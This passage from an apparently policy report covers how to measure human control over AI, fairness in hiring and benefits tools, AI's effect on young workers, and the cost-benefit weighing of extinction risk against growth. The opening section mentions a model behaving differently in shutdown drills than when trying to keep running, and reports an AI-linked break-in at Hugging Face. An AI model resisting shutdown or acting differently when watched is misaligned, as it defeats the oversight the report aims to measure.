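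Suppose a company runs 12 drills a year and stops the system within ten minutes each time. That is useful evidence, but by the same bound as before, the switch could still fail about one time in five. A model may also behave differently in a drill than when it is really trying to keep running. It would help if outsiders chose when to hold the drills and gave no warning.

Shutdown time should be measured from when the misbehaviour starts, because nobody can stop what they haven't noticed. According to Mission Local, OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May 2026, weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI says it is still an open question what the company knew and when. A quick shutdown at the end of a sequence like that would be weak evidence of human control. Companies could therefore publish both the time from the first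 bad action to its discovery and the time from discovery to shutdown.

The share of a model's copies that its developer can stop also matters. A company can halt copies on its own servers, but it can't recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded. For such a model that share is close to zero, however fast the company's internal drills are. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both Californian bills, made this point when he stopped short of calling for a complete pause in AI development.

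### Whether regulators have access and staff

Control by public authorities is easier to measure. Useful indicators include the share of new frontier models that a public institute tests before release, how many days it has to test them, and whether it has access to logs and to versions of the model without safeguards. The missed test of Claude Mythos 5.1 would lower Britain's score on the first indicator.

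The number of days of access also doesn't show what investigators were allowed to examine. OpenAI let researchers from two non-profit groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face attack. Mission Local reports that they could look only at the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and that they agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had investigated the problem. An indicator for access could list the questions investigators wanted to answer and give the share they were free to pursue. A short visit with no conditions could then score higher than a longer, restricted investigation.

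The number of technical experts per company overseen is one measure of a regulator's staffing, and its budget is a rough substitute. The delay before someone reads an incident report is a better indicator of whether the regulator has enough staff. California's emergency office must review every report a developer files, but the law sets no deadline. The office could include the median delay, in days, in its first summary.

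Some states are turning to private auditors to add capacity. In 2026, Illinois passed the first state law requiring outside safety audits. In September, California adopted a framework for independent audits and a public registry of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The number of registered auditors will be easy to publish, but a large number would not mean that the audits are strict. An audit that finds nothing wrong is also ambiguous, because the company may be safe or the auditor may have missed problems.

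A regulator could estimate how many faults its audits miss by occasionally sending two auditors to the same company without letting them confer. If one finds 10 faults, the other finds 8, and 4 appear on both lists, the second auditor has found 4 of the first one's 10, which suggests that the second auditor finds about 40 percent of all faults. The 8 faults would then be 40 percent of a total of about 20. The auditors have found 14 between them, so about 6 remain. The estimate will be too low if both tend to notice the same obvious faults, but neither audit alone could provide one.

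## Measuring equity

The basic method of measuring equity is to break figures down by group, because an average can hide a group's loss. Evaluators can apply it to how a system treats the people it judges, who gets to use helpful AI, and who gains income or loses work as AI spreads. A country can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a company's hiring software might treat every applicant alike in the same year that the company stops hiring beginners.

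| Subject | Measure | Calculation | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Impact ratio | A group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group | Records of decisions |
| Access | Coverage | The share of each group's potential beneficiaries who actually use the service | Usage records and surveys |
| Income and work | Relative employment | A group's employment compared with its level if it had kept pace with similar workers | Payroll or tax records |

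### Comparing selection rates

If a hiring tool passes 30 percent of the applicants in one group and 20 percent in another, the impact ratio is 0.20 / 0.30, or 0.67. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice harms a group whether or not the employer intended it. This benchmark isn't the legal test for discrimination, and the federal employment commission describes it as "merely a rule of thumb" (quoted in Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing the Audits*).

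The ratio does not account for the number of applicants. With 100 applicants in each group, a gap between 30 and 20 percent could easily be luck. If both groups had the same chance of passing, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in ten. With 1,000 in each group, luck is not a plausible explanation. A large employer's tool can also clear the benchmark when the gap affects many people. If it passes 30 percent of one group and 25.5 percent of another, the ratio is 0.85, but with 10,000 applicants in each group it passes 450 fewer people from the second.

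The result also depends on whether the evaluator counts approvals or refusals. If a benefits office approves 98 percent of one group's claims and 96 percent of another's, the impact ratio is 0.98, which looks close to equal, but the office refuses the second group's claims twice as often. When refusals are rare and harmful, the office should compare refusal rates.

A more basic limitation is that an impact ratio doesn't show whether the decisions were right. To check that, evaluators need to know who was actually qualified or eligible. They can then compare how often the system makes errors in each group.

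### When fairness measures conflict

Error rates are also difficult to use because there are several of them, and they can lead to different conclusions. Suppose the benefits office receives 1,000 claims from each of two regions. In the first region 50 percent of the claims are ineligible, perhaps because a confusing form leads people to apply for the wrong benefit, and in the second 20 percent are. These percentages are the base rates. The office's AI system is equally precise in both regions, so 80 percent of the claims it refuses are ineligible. Its detection rate is also the same in both, at 60 percent of ineligible claims.

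| | First region | Second region |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible claims | 500 | 200 |
| Ineligible claims refused | 300 | 120 |
| Eligible claims | 500 | 800 |
| Eligible claims refused | 75 | 30 |
| Precision | 80 percent | 80 percent |
| Detection rate | 60 percent | 60 percent |
| False positive rate | 15 percent | 3.75 percent |

The false positive rate is the share of eligible people whom the system refuses, the same indicator the office chose earlier. An eligible person in the first region is four times as likely to lose out. The programmers haven't made a mistake that they could fix, because once the other three quantities are set, the false positive rate follows from them. If p is the base rate, then

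false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × detection rate

For the first region this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.6, or 0.15, and for the second 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.6, or 0.0375.

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2016) derived this formula and concluded that when base rates differ, a system with equal precision for two groups cannot also have equal false positive rates and equal detection rates. People now often call this result the impossibility theorem of fairness. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan reached the same conclusion independently at about the same time. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the system never refuses an eligible claim.

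The best-known case is COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk label. Chouldechova puts these false positive rates at 45 and 23 percent. But a given score meant roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. The published figures imply that about 62 percent of the black defendants labelled high-risk reoffended, and about 59 percent of the white ones. The critics and defenders of COMPAS were therefore both right about the measure they had chosen. Some gap in the error rates was unavoidable because 51 percent of the black defendants and 39 percent of the white defendants reoffended.

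Which measure should take priority depends on what happens to the people the system selects. If a high-risk label brings a longer sentence, false positives matter most, because the people wrongly labelled have the most to lose. When a score is used to decide who receives support, the worse mistake is to miss somebody who needed it. By this reasoning, a benefits office that flags claimants for fraud investigation should watch its false positive rates.

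Bringing the first region's rate down to 3.75 percent would equalise the rates, but with precision still at 80 percent, the system could then catch only 15 percent of the ineligible claims there, 75 instead of 300. In practice it would probably catch more, since a system that refused only the clearest cases should become more precise. The office might do better to rewrite the form, which would lower the base rate and shrink the gap without letting more ineligible claims through.

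Base rates can also be wrong. Court records count the people whom the police caught and prosecutors charged, so if officers patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its recorded rate of reoffending will be too high. Overall equality can hide gaps within a group. Chouldechova found that the difference in false positives between black and white defendants persisted even among people with few earlier offences who were charged with minor ones. Evaluators have to decide how finely to divide the groups, and finer divisions leave fewer people in each.

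### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City was the first place in the world to make employers measure bias in their hiring software. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers employers that use software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. They must have an independent auditor check the software for bias every year, post a summary of the results on their websites and tell applicants that they use the software.

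The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires auditors to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Asian women. If a tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median score of all applicants. They must also state how many applicants they left out because sex or race was unknown. They may skip the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data.

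The law sets no score that a tool must reach. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the department's guide for employers, explains that the law does not require them to act on a bad result, though other laws against discrimination still apply. The hope was that publicity would push employers towards fairer tools.

Few employers published audits or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The Ada Lovelace Institute found only about 20 employers in all of New York that had completed and published one.

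Nobody can tell from these numbers how many employers broke the law. The law applies only where the software's output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other criterion or is used to overrule human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether their software qualifies, so two companies can use the same product and have different duties. When the researchers wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such software, may consider itself exempt, or may have posted the report somewhere hard to find. The compliance rate therefore can't be calculated, because the number of employers the law covers is unknown. The researchers call this "null compliance". Their sample also came mostly from employers that recruit at Cornell University, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses.

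In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined the city's enforcement and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. A mayor who saw only the department's figure would have thought that about 97 percent of these companies were complying.

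The Comptroller's staff also tested the complaints system by calling the city's hotline about hiring software. Three quarters of the test calls never reached the department. The department relied on complaints to find violations, so a low number of complaints would not have shown that employers were complying. The department has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It now has a larger budget and more staff, and its new commissioner, Sam Levine, has made algorithmic decisions an early priority, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). As with incident counts, a rise in recorded violations in 2027 may only reflect closer inspection.

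### What the published ratios cannot show

Most of the ratios that employers published look good, with only nine of the 386 in *Null Compliance* below 0.8. The tools may be fair, but employers with bad results also have a strong reason not to post them. Auditors told other researchers that many of the tools on the market miss the benchmark, and that some clients paid for an audit and then kept it private. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more than the city's fines, which come to at most about $547,500 a year. The incentive to hide a bad ratio may have grown since December 2025, when New York State amended its human rights law so that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effect alone. Federal agencies, however, are under a presidential order to give such cases low priority, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

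Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found that 53 percent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Much of the difference between this figure and the nine in 386 comes from counting audits rather than ratios. A full audit can have 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for combinations. If low ratios occurred at random at a rate of nine in 386, about 42 percent of full audits would still contain one. A newspaper could truthfully report either that 2 percent of ratios fail or that about half of audits do, giving readers opposite impressions.

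Missing data make both figures doubtful. In 83 percent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool passes 150 of 500 men and 135 of 500 women, for a ratio of 0.9, and the sex of another 100 applicants is unknown. If all 100 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 135 / 600 and the ratio would fall to 0.75. If they were all women whom it passed, the ratio would rise to 1.31. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for the published audits and found that, under the deliberately extreme worst-case assumption, 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the share was 28 percent. The city does not let auditors use software to guess applicants' race or sex, which avoids wrong guesses but leaves the data missing.

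For tools that give scores, comparing the share of each group above the median can miss disparities in who is selected. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), who work for Holistic AI, a company that carries out these audits, argue in *Local Law 144* that the measure cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0.25.

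A ratio may not describe the employer that posts it, because auditors can pool data from many companies that use the same tool. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer. Some audits used invented test data, including scores from a random number generator, which can't be used to measure how the tool treats real applicants. In small groups, one person can also change the ratio substantially. In the city's worked example, three of 12 Asian women score above the median, for a ratio of 0.33, and one more would raise it to 0.44.

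The law also omits age and disability. It doesn't require the hiring ratios that human recruiters produced before the software was adopted, so there is no baseline. If a company's recruiters had a ratio of 0.6 and its new tool has 0.75, the tool has made hiring more equal but will look like a failure. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) points out that a system with equal hiring ratios can still be unfair if applicants cannot correct its mistakes.

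Some of these gaps would be easy to close. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to send every audit to the regulator, which would publish them all in a permanent archive. At present, some employers replace each year's audit with the next. With the archive and a figure for human decisions, the city could at least see whether ratios were improving. The effect on workers is harder to measure, but New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how hiring and other algorithmic tools affect employees.

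### Access and who benefits

Checking algorithms for unfairness misses people whom no AI service reaches. Coverage measures this gap by counting the people who actually use a service, rather than everyone to whom it is nominally available. Suppose 80 percent of city pupils have the devices for an AI tutor and three quarters of those use it, while 40 percent of rural pupils have the devices and half of those use it. Coverage is then 60 percent in the city and 20 percent in the countryside, a difference that a ministry might miss if it counted only the schools with a licence.

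Equal coverage can still bring unequal benefits. In a randomised trial in Sierra Leone, pupils had eight weeks of lessons in which teachers used Google's Gemini as a tutor. Google DeepMind reported in June 2026 that the average gain in mathematics was 0.26 standard deviations, which is more than a year of typical progress and would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile of pupils without the tutor. Stronger pupils gained most. Google was reporting on its own product, but random assignment makes it unlikely that the gain came simply from keener pupils choosing the tutor.

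Whether this result is good for equity depends on which groups are compared. Sierra Leone is one of the world's poorest countries, so a large gain there helps narrow the gap with richer ones. Within the classroom, the gap between stronger and weaker students widened. If the stronger half gained 0.36 standard deviations and the weaker half 0.16 (invented figures that average 0.26), the gap between them grew by 0.2 even though both halves learned more.

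If an AI tutor helps weaker pupils but helps stronger ones more, it would look like a failure on an indicator that tracks only the gap between them, while a tutor that just made stronger pupils worse would look like a success. It is better to publish the weakest group's gain next to the gap, which in this case would show that the weaker pupils had benefited. A minister could then ask whether extra teaching time would help them catch up. Trials can't determine how much more a gain should count when it goes to a struggling pupil, because that is a value judgement.

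### Young workers and jobs

The closest thing to an ongoing measure of who loses work to AI comes from the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do, then track employment by age from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026.

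The data show no widespread displacement among workers as a whole. Employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed occupations. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, however, it fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two exposed groups is therefore 19 percent lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in the other three. A year earlier the shortfall was 15 percent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

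The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more, and base pay has moved little. A government that tracked layoffs or wages would therefore have seen almost no change, and neither figure would include people who never got a first job.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused the pattern they describe. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists attributed the pattern to interest rates when the paper's first version came out in 2025. The evidence for that is weak, since the gap barely changes when the researchers adjust for each occupation's exposure to interest rates, and it kept widening long after rates peaked. The decline is also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist their own work, as one would expect if AI were responsible.

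A more serious objection is that education may explain the gap. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation reduces the difference to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so it could be zero. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates. But AI may also be best at what people learn in college, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect being measured. Employment in exposed and less exposed jobs had also diverged before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP records do.

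The French evidence is partly consistent with this. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. The two findings are compatible because hiring reacts much sooner than headcount. If an occupation of 1,000 people normally loses and hires 100 a year, a 20 percent cut in hiring shrinks it by only 2 percent in the first year. An evaluator who looked only at headcount would probably miss the change.

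Canada is the stronger counterexample. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a generally weak market for beginners. In the American data, employment grew in the less exposed jobs, and the contrast with exposed jobs is the main reason to suspect AI. The countries may differ, for example in how fast companies adopted AI, or one of the comparisons may reflect something other than AI. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen don't regard any single study as definitive, including their own, according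 to *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of their revised paper.

For now, the American and French results justify watching young people's hiring closely, but they don't justify quoting 19 percent as the share of jobs that AI has destroyed. The measure also doesn't track the people who weren't hired. Some may have found equally good work in less exposed occupations, and others may be unemployed. Brookings describes research on which groups and places are most exposed and which are most likely to adapt if jobs disappear, and both affect how much harm a lost job does. A tax authority could follow everyone who leaves education in a given year, including those who never find a job, and compare their incomes five years later with those of people who left before ChatGPT. It could also break the results down by sex, since women are on average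 in more exposed occupations.

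## Combining the goals in a single score

An evaluator who has measured all four goals has figures in units that can't be added together: a percentage of GDP, incidents per million uses, an impact ratio, and minutes until shutdown. A minister choosing between two policies still has to decide whether a gain on one goal is worth a loss on another. Economists usually convert the figures into money, and index makers convert them into points. Both conversions depend on somebody's judgment of what each goal is worth, and that judgment is hard to see in the final number.

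### What a lower risk of extinction is worth

Cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses in money, so it needs a price for the risk of death. Governments infer one from the choices people make about small risks. If workers want an extra $1,000 to take a job that raises their chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 workers together receive $10 million for one expected death. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life, and American agencies set it at roughly $10 million.

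In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applies a $10 million value of life to the chance that AI kills everyone. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is then worth 0.01 × $10 million, or $100,000 a person, which is more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger falls within the next two decades, people could pay $5,000 a year for 20 years. That is nearly 6 percent of GDP, which Jones rounds to 5. The calculation leaves out people not yet born. The United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, although Jones sees little sign that 4 percent was the right amount.

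Paying $100,000 makes sense only if the money removes the whole risk, so Jones builds a model in which it removes part of it:

risk = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends on safety, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, x is the share of GDP spent on safety each year, and α is how quickly spending works. In the baseline case, δ₀ is 1 percent, φ is one half, and the danger arrives after ten years. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, which makes α about 6.9. People should raise spending until another dollar of consumption is worth as much as the safety it could buy. In the model's baseline case, that point is 15.8 percent of GDP a year.

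Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with different values, including risks between 0 and 2 percent. In 65 percent of the runs, the best choice was to spend at least 1 percent of GDP a year. In 33 percent, the best choice was to spend nothing, because the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it.

These results may be unreliable because the model seems to count the effect of ten years' spending but the cost of only one. This is apparently because it measures the value of life in years of consumption, while its spending period lasts ten years. According to Jones's slides from August 2025, spending a year's GDP would lower the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent. That costs $85,000 a person and, at $10 million a life, is worth $25,000. In the baseline, spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person and, by the model's formula, lowers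 the risk to about 0.67 percent, which is worth $33,000.

If the cost covers all ten years, the best amount to spend in the baseline is nothing. The risk would have to be above roughly 2.4 percent to justify any spending, and many of the runs that justified spending would no longer do so. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At 5 percent, the model with the full cost would still justify spending about 8 percent of GDP a year. But a reader who believes the risk is 1 percent has no reason to accept heavy spending unless safety spending works better than Jones assumes or future people count too.

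### How much risk growth is worth

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calculates how large a chance of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. He assumes that each year of running AI raises consumption by 10 percent and brings a 1 percent chance of extinction. Another year is worth it as long as 10 percent more consumption outweighs 1 percent of the value of staying alive, so people should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. In the United States the ratio is now about six, since a year of life is worth about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000.

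The ratio rises as people get richer, because another purchase matters less and another year of a good life matters more. How fast it rises depends on the curvature of utility, the economists' term for how well off somebody is. A common formula is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

where c is consumption as a multiple of today's, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and ū sets how much better it is to be alive than dead. When γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + ln c, which is log utility.

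With log utility the ratio rises slowly, from six to ten only when ln c reaches 4 and people are about 55 times richer. That takes 40 years at 10 percent growth, with a 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent, chance of extinction along the way. American GDP per person only doubled in the past 40 years, according to SIEPR's *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?*. When γ is 2, the ratio is 7c − 1 and reaches ten after 4.5 years, when people are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk of extinction. When γ is 3, people should stop after 2.4 years and a 2 percent risk.

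The table shows why curvature matters so much. It applies the same formula to a simpler gamble, in which either consumption jumps at once or everybody dies, and gives the highest chance of death worth accepting.

| Consumption rises to | Log utility | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 10 percent | 8 percent | 6 percent |
| 10 times today's | 28 percent | 13 percent | 8 percent |
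| 55 times today's | 40 percent | 14 percent | 8 percent |
| Infinity | 100 percent | 14 percent | 8 percent |

Under log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, so more growth can always justify more risk. When the risk-aversion parameter γ is 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today. Utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better and would not justify more than a one-in-seven chance of death.

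Jones also works out a version in which people face a single risk at the start and consumption would grow by 2 percent a year even without AI. The highest acceptable risk is then 35 percent with near-log utility, 4.9 percent when γ is 2 and 1.9 percent when γ is 3. Jones's later slides summarize the results for γ of 2 and 3 as "2% or less", which is correct only when γ is 3.

These limits rise sharply if AI also lengthens people's lives. If it cuts the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years. Jones also discounts the future by 1 percent a year, so the value of a constant stream of good years is proportional to 1 / (0.01 + 0.01) before the change and 1 / (0.01 + 0.005) after it. Life becomes a third more valuable, which justifies accepting up to a 25 percent chance of losing it. With the growth in consumption added, the limits are 29 percent when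 γ is 2 and 26.5 percent when γ is 3. Curvature hardly matters here, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does.

This result is the strongest argument for speed in Jones's models, but it compares AI now with no AI ever. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until the risk is lower. If AI would halve the death rate, a five-year delay would lead to the deaths of about 2.5 percent of the population. The delay would still be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 2.5 percentage points. A smaller cut might be enough, since many of those who died would be old.

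The models also imply that rich and poor people should disagree about how much risk to accept. When γ is 2, a person with half the average American consumption should want to run the AI for about 11 years and accept an 11 percent risk of extinction, compared with 4 percent for the average person. Somebody with twice the average should want to stop at once. All three would face the same risk of extinction, so no single choice would suit them all.

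### Unknown probabilities and future people

Nobody can measure the yearly risk, and Jones calls his figures of 1 and 2 percent "completely made up". Yet moving from 1 to 2 percent lowers the total risk that people with log utility should accept from 33 percent to zero. At 2 percent, people should stop when a year of life is worth five times a year's consumption. It is already worth six, so even people with log utility should never start.

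Some economists think the uncertainty matters less than this suggests. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare scenarios from abundance to extinction and find that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large spending on safety. In their model, only unbounded utility, such as log utility, can make the risk worth taking, and even then it is worth paying a lot to reduce it. They are probably right that the case for spending on safety is robust, but a government that accepts it still doesn't know whether to spend 0.1 percent of GDP or 8 percent.

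*The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance on assessing policies before approving them, offers a partial solution to this problem. It says that estimating probabilities is "often challenging and subjective", and has officials calculate a switching value, the level at which an assumption would change the decision. The 2.4 percent threshold above is a switching value, as is the break-even risk of 3.3 percent a year in the Canadian growth case. People who disagree about the size of the risk may still agree on whether it is above or below 2.4 percent.

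Most people would also say that extinction is worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, because it prevents all later lives. Jones's models treat a 10 percent chance of extinction and the certain death of 10 percent of the population as equally bad, since either gives each person a 10 percent chance of dying. The spending model can include future people by adding their welfare to the value of what would be lost. Counting a future population the size of today's, each with a life worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, triples that value and raises the best spending from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP. In the corrected baseline, which counts ten years of cost, the best spending rises from zero to about 2.7 percent, so spending is justified there only if future people are counted.

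Giving more weight to the future doesn't always favour caution. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount rate does, because an endless future is at stake and wealth adds only a limited amount to its value. But if AI also halves the death rate, future generations live longer too. In one of Jones's cases with very low discounting, even a 90 percent chance of extinction becomes worth taking. Few people would accept that conclusion, which seems a good reason to distrust the model at such low discount rates.

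Discounting causes a further problem. The discount rate partly reflects the chance that a catastrophe will prevent future benefits, so the greater that chance seems, the less those benefits count. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* allows 1 percent a year for catastrophe, and this is included in the British rate of 1.5 percent a year for effects on life and health. At that rate, a health benefit worth £1 million in 50 years is worth £475,000 today. If officials came to believe that the chance of catastrophe was 3 percent a year, the rate would rise to 3.5 percent and the same benefit would be worth £179,000.

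*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that acknowledging extinction risk therefore reduces the incentive to prevent it, because a more doubtful future seems less worth protecting. The effect is weaker for a policy that removes most of the risk. Lowering the chance of catastrophe from 3 to 1 percent a year would also lower the discount rate, raising the value of that benefit from £179,000 back to £475,000. An appraisal should include this gain, which a fixed discount rate would leave out.

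### Weighting gains by income

Cost-benefit analysis normally counts a pound the same whoever gets it. Distributional weights change that by counting a pound for more when it goes to a poorer group:

weight = (average income / group income)^η

The exponent η measures how fast the value of extra money falls as income rises, and is the same quantity as γ in Jones's models. If η is 1.4, a group with half the average income has a weight of 2^1.4, or 2.64, and a group with twice the average has a weight of 0.38.

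In the earlier example, 90 workers gained £1,000 each and 10 lost £5,000 each, a net gain of £40,000. If the 90 have average incomes and the 10 earn half as much, then at η = 1.4 the weighted gain is £90,000 and the weighted loss is £50,000 × 2.64, or £132,000, which leaves a net loss of £42,000. At this η, the policy counts as a failure if the losers earn less than about two thirds of the average.

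British officials may use such weights. The Green Book's formula uses median incomes, adjusted for household size, and sets η at 1.3. Officials who use weights must show the weighted and unweighted results side by side, so a minister can see how much the weights change the result. If a proposal aims to redistribute or has very large effects on different groups, officials should also estimate how it affects each group's welfare.

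The United States had similar guidance for a little over a year. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal rule-making, issued a new version of Circular A-4, its instructions for analysing regulations. The circular recommended η = 1.4 to agencies that wanted to use weights, still required unweighted estimates, and let agencies treat the weighted estimate as the main one if it was at least as informative (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*).

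In *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), President Trump then ordered the Office of Management and Budget to return to the 2003 version, which it did in February 2025. Two months later, the office's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) also restored the 1992 guidance on federal programmes. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) describes the weights as a new option in the 2023 text, so American agencies lost that option when the older text returned.

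The change also affects how agencies count rare disasters. The 2003 circular assumes by default that people are neutral about risk, which the 2023 version did not. A risk-neutral analyst treats a 1 percent chance of losing half of one's income as a loss of 0.5 percent. With η = 1.4, the same risk is as bad as a certain loss of about 0.8 percent, because a dollar matters more to people when they have less income. The gap widens as the possible loss grows, so the return to the 2003 circular matters most for the kind of harm people fear from advanced AI.

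One objection to weights is that a government can help poor people more cheaply through taxes and benefits than by changing its AI policy. That is often true, but as with the claim that growth pays for compensation, the objection holds only if the government actually provides the help. Another objection is that weights based on income leave out a lot. They would count a translator's lost pay but not the harm to a worker whom a hiring tool rejects because of race and who then finds an equally well-paid job elsewhere.

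The choice of η is also uncertain, and the British government uses two values. Treasury guidance puts the plausible range at 1.0 to 1.5. It uses 1.0 for discounting, where a higher value would make benefits to a richer future count for less, while the Green Book uses 1.3 for weights. The choice doesn't affect the result for the 100 workers, since the policy fails at either value. But in Jones's first model, the acceptable chance of extinction falls from 33 percent if γ is 1.0 to about 11 percent at 1.3 and about 8 percent at 1.5.

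The Green Book doesn't let officials rely on a single figure. It tells them to consider harms and benefits that nobody can price, and it forbids them to reject a proposal just because the ratio of benefits to costs is below some threshold. One reason is that the ratio depends on whether an effect is counted as a benefit or as a reduction in costs. Suppose an AI system costs £10 million, raises output by £12 million and prevents £5 million of fraud. If the prevented fraud counts as a benefit, the ratio is 17 / 10, or 1.7. If it counts as a reduction in costs, the ratio is 12 / 5, or 2.4. The net gain is £7 million either way.

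### Building a composite index

Some goals have no monetary value that people would accept. A composite index does not need one, because it scores a policy on each goal and combines the scores. Its makers have to choose a scale, a set of weights and a way of averaging, and each choice can change which policy ranks highest.

The table shows two invented policies, which score between 0 (worst) and 1 (best) on each goal.

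| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Safety | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Equity | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Control | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.650 | 0.625 |
| Geometric mean | 0.603 | 0.624 |

A ranks first on the arithmetic mean, which adds the four scores and divides by four, but B ranks first on the geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the fourth root.

With the arithmetic mean, a gain of 0.3 on growth exactly offsets a loss of 0.3 on safety, whatever the policy's starting scores. With the geometric mean, the same gain raises the combined score more on a goal where the policy scores low. Raising A's safety from 0.3 to 0.4 would increase its combined score by about 7 percent, but raising its growth from 0.9 to 1.0 would increase it by less than 3 percent. With a perfect score on growth, A would reach 0.619, still behind B.

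The geometric mean suits people who think a policy should do tolerably well on every goal. It still lets growth make up for some loss of safety, so people who reject that trade-off need a minimum safety score that no gain elsewhere can offset. Any policy that scores zero on one goal also gets a total of zero, so the results depend heavily on where each scale starts.

Most indices set the scale by the worst and best cases in the comparison:

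score = (value − worst) / (best − worst)

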